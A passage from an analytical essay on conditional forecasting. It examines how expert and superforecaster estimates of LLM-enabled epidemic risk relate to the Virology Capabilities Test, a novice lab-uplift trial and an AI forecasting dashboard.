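The apparent success of these conditional forecasts depends on how one classifies Georgia. The state had already begun to reopen when the experts answered, and three days later it extended its shelter-in-place order for people at high risk. If Georgia is counted as continuing to loosen restrictions, the average error rises from 15% to 34% for the scenarios that occurred and falls from 68% to 49% for those that did not. Washington was also a mixed case, because it reopened 25 of its 39 counties and the question was about all of them. People who write conditional questions should say in advance what will count as meeting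 the condition, and this applies equally to conditions such as "if AGI is built".

### Language models and the risk of an epidemic

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) studied a much rarer event, a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. Working with the Forecasting Research Institute, they recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Participants estimated the probability of such an epidemic, then estimated it again under 13 assumptions about what language models could do.

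The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a language model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test in early 2026. The generalists gave similar answers. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes the test as 322 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory work, developed with 57 virologists.

The experts also thought safeguards would greatly reduce the risk. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their models' weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and if the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

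Let C be the condition about the virology test and D the epidemic. The ceiling on risk ratios from the conditional trees study also limits P(C) here. For one person who gives the two median answers,

P(C) × 1.5% ≤ 0.3%, so P(C) ≤ 20%

If the probability of C were exactly 20%, the risk without C would be zero, which is hard to believe. At 10%, it would be 0.17%, and at 5%, 0.24%. The median participant didn't expect a model to match the top team until after 2030, so a low probability for early 2026 fits well with the other two answers.

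The group's medians need not obey this limit, even if every member does. Here are three invented forecasters.

| Forecaster | P(C) | P(D\|C) | P(D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5% | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Y | 60% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Z | 60% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Median | 60% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

All three are coherent, but multiplying the first two medians gives a 0.9% chance of both C and an epidemic, which is three times the median chance of an epidemic. So a reader can't use the published 0.3% and 1.5% to work out how likely the panel thought C was.

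The limit also assumes that participants understood the 0.3% as an unconditional risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* presents it that way but also calls it a "baseline", which some participants may have taken to mean the risk if AI didn't improve. In that case, 0.3% and 1.5% are both conditional and put no limit on P(C). Someone who gave C even odds would put the overall risk at 0.9%. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* appears to make a before-and-after comparison of this kind. In its model, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make viruses as complex as influenza and also helps them plan attacks.

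### After a model passed the test

Participants answered between December 2024 and February 2025. By April, OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team of virologists. TIME reported the study under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict", in effect treating the 1.5% as the new unconditional risk.

A standard argument for doing so is that if someone learns only C, their new probability for D should equal their old P(D|C). Someone who had said 0.3% overall and 1.5% given C should therefore have moved to 1.5% on hearing about o3.

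However, when people learn that a condition has been met, they usually also learn how and when it was met, and what else has or hasn't happened. The virology test result came about a year before the date in the question. The institute also thought that models had probably met another of the study's conditions, by doing well on long-form questions about creating biological threats. The risk given both conditions could be higher than 1.5%, or lower if the early result suggested that the virology test was easier than people had assumed and a weaker sign of practical skill.

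The group's estimate of the risk given C also depends on the pooling method. In the invented panel, the two people who considered C likely also considered it less dangerous than X did. Conditioning the linear pool on C gives those two more weight, so the pooled estimate is 0.9%, while the median of the three conditional answers is 1.5%.

A later survey gives some idea of whether people changed their forecasts. Some months after o3's result, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs*. They again asked about a human-caused outbreak in 2028, but broadened the definition slightly to include outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was 0.3%, the same as before the condition was met, and at least three-quarters of the panel gave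 1% or less.

That is far from the 1.5% that the earlier answers would suggest. But the two panels had different members, so the gap doesn't show that anyone failed to update as they had said they would. Some of the 77 may also have been unaware of o3's result or never thought the test important. According to TIME, the institute planned to ask the original experts again to see whether their estimates had risen as predicted, which would be a much better check.

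### Forecasts before and after a laboratory trial

Parry and colleagues questioned their panel twice, before and after it learned the result of a trial by the nonprofit Active Site. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use only the internet, and the others could also use leading language models from mid-2025. The main outcome was the share who completed all three core tasks.

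| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster's prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist's prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Median prediction, whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The panel had expected the models to more than double the success rate, but the models made no significant difference. Of the 65 people who answered the second survey, 26 then lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

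Leaving an estimate unchanged can be reasonable. Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, so chance could easily hide a real effect. Hong and colleagues later combined all five of the trial's tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. People with access to the models also tended to get further through the procedures. And the risk in 2028 depends on newer models than those in the trial.

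Parry and colleagues asked the panel to imagine a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and the answers allow a rough check on the size of the revision. The median outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of the novices with language models succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if 50% did. These points lie almost on a straight line, so a coherent forecaster who expected a success rate of 27% should start with a risk of a little over 0.7% and lower it to 0.3% after learning that the true rate was 5%. The median forecaster expected 27% but started at 0.3% and ended at 0.2%, a smaller revision than these answers imply.

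This may mean that people hadn't connected their view of the trial with their view of the risk. But the comparison again combines medians from different questions, and the hypothetical trial used newer models than the real one. People had also seen one another's forecasts before the second survey, so the trial wasn't their only new information. Comparing each person's conditional answer with their own later estimate would avoid the problem with medians.

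The trial also suggests a legitimate reason to abandon the 1.5% forecast. In early 2025, a forecaster might have seen a 40% chance that a model able to pass the virology test would also greatly help novices in the laboratory. If they put the yearly risk at 3.3% with such help and 0.3% without it, their risk given a pass was 0.4 × 3.3% + 0.6 × 0.3% = 1.5%. If the trial then persuades them that the chance of such help is only 10%, their estimate falls to 0.6%. They have updated correctly, even though a model passed the test and they no longer believe the 1.5%.

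### Supposing and learning

Psychologists have tested more directly whether people update as their conditional probabilities imply. In 2012, Jiaying Zhao, Daniel Osherson and colleagues reported three experiments that compared the probabilities people gave when supposing something was true with those they gave after learning it was. The two differed substantially, and supposing had a smaller effect than learning. If that held for expert panels, conditional forecasts would understate how much experts will change their minds. If anything, the biorisk surveys suggest the opposite, so correcting conditional forecasts in either direction would be premature.

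AI forecasters may make this easier to study. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which four leading language models estimate catastrophic risks. Each model also predicts the highest score that any AI will have on an index of capabilities six months later, then re-estimates the risks assuming that the score lands at the 75th percentile of that prediction. By definition, its forecast implies a 25% chance of a score at least that high, so the condition's likelihood doesn't need a separate question. In September 2026, the estimated risk of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high under this assumption, which would raise the dashboard's 0.47% to about 0.67%.

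The actual score for March 2027 will show how far each condition was met. The institute could then ask for the risk estimates again, but it would have to ask the same four models, because the dashboard replaces its forecasters as better ones come out.
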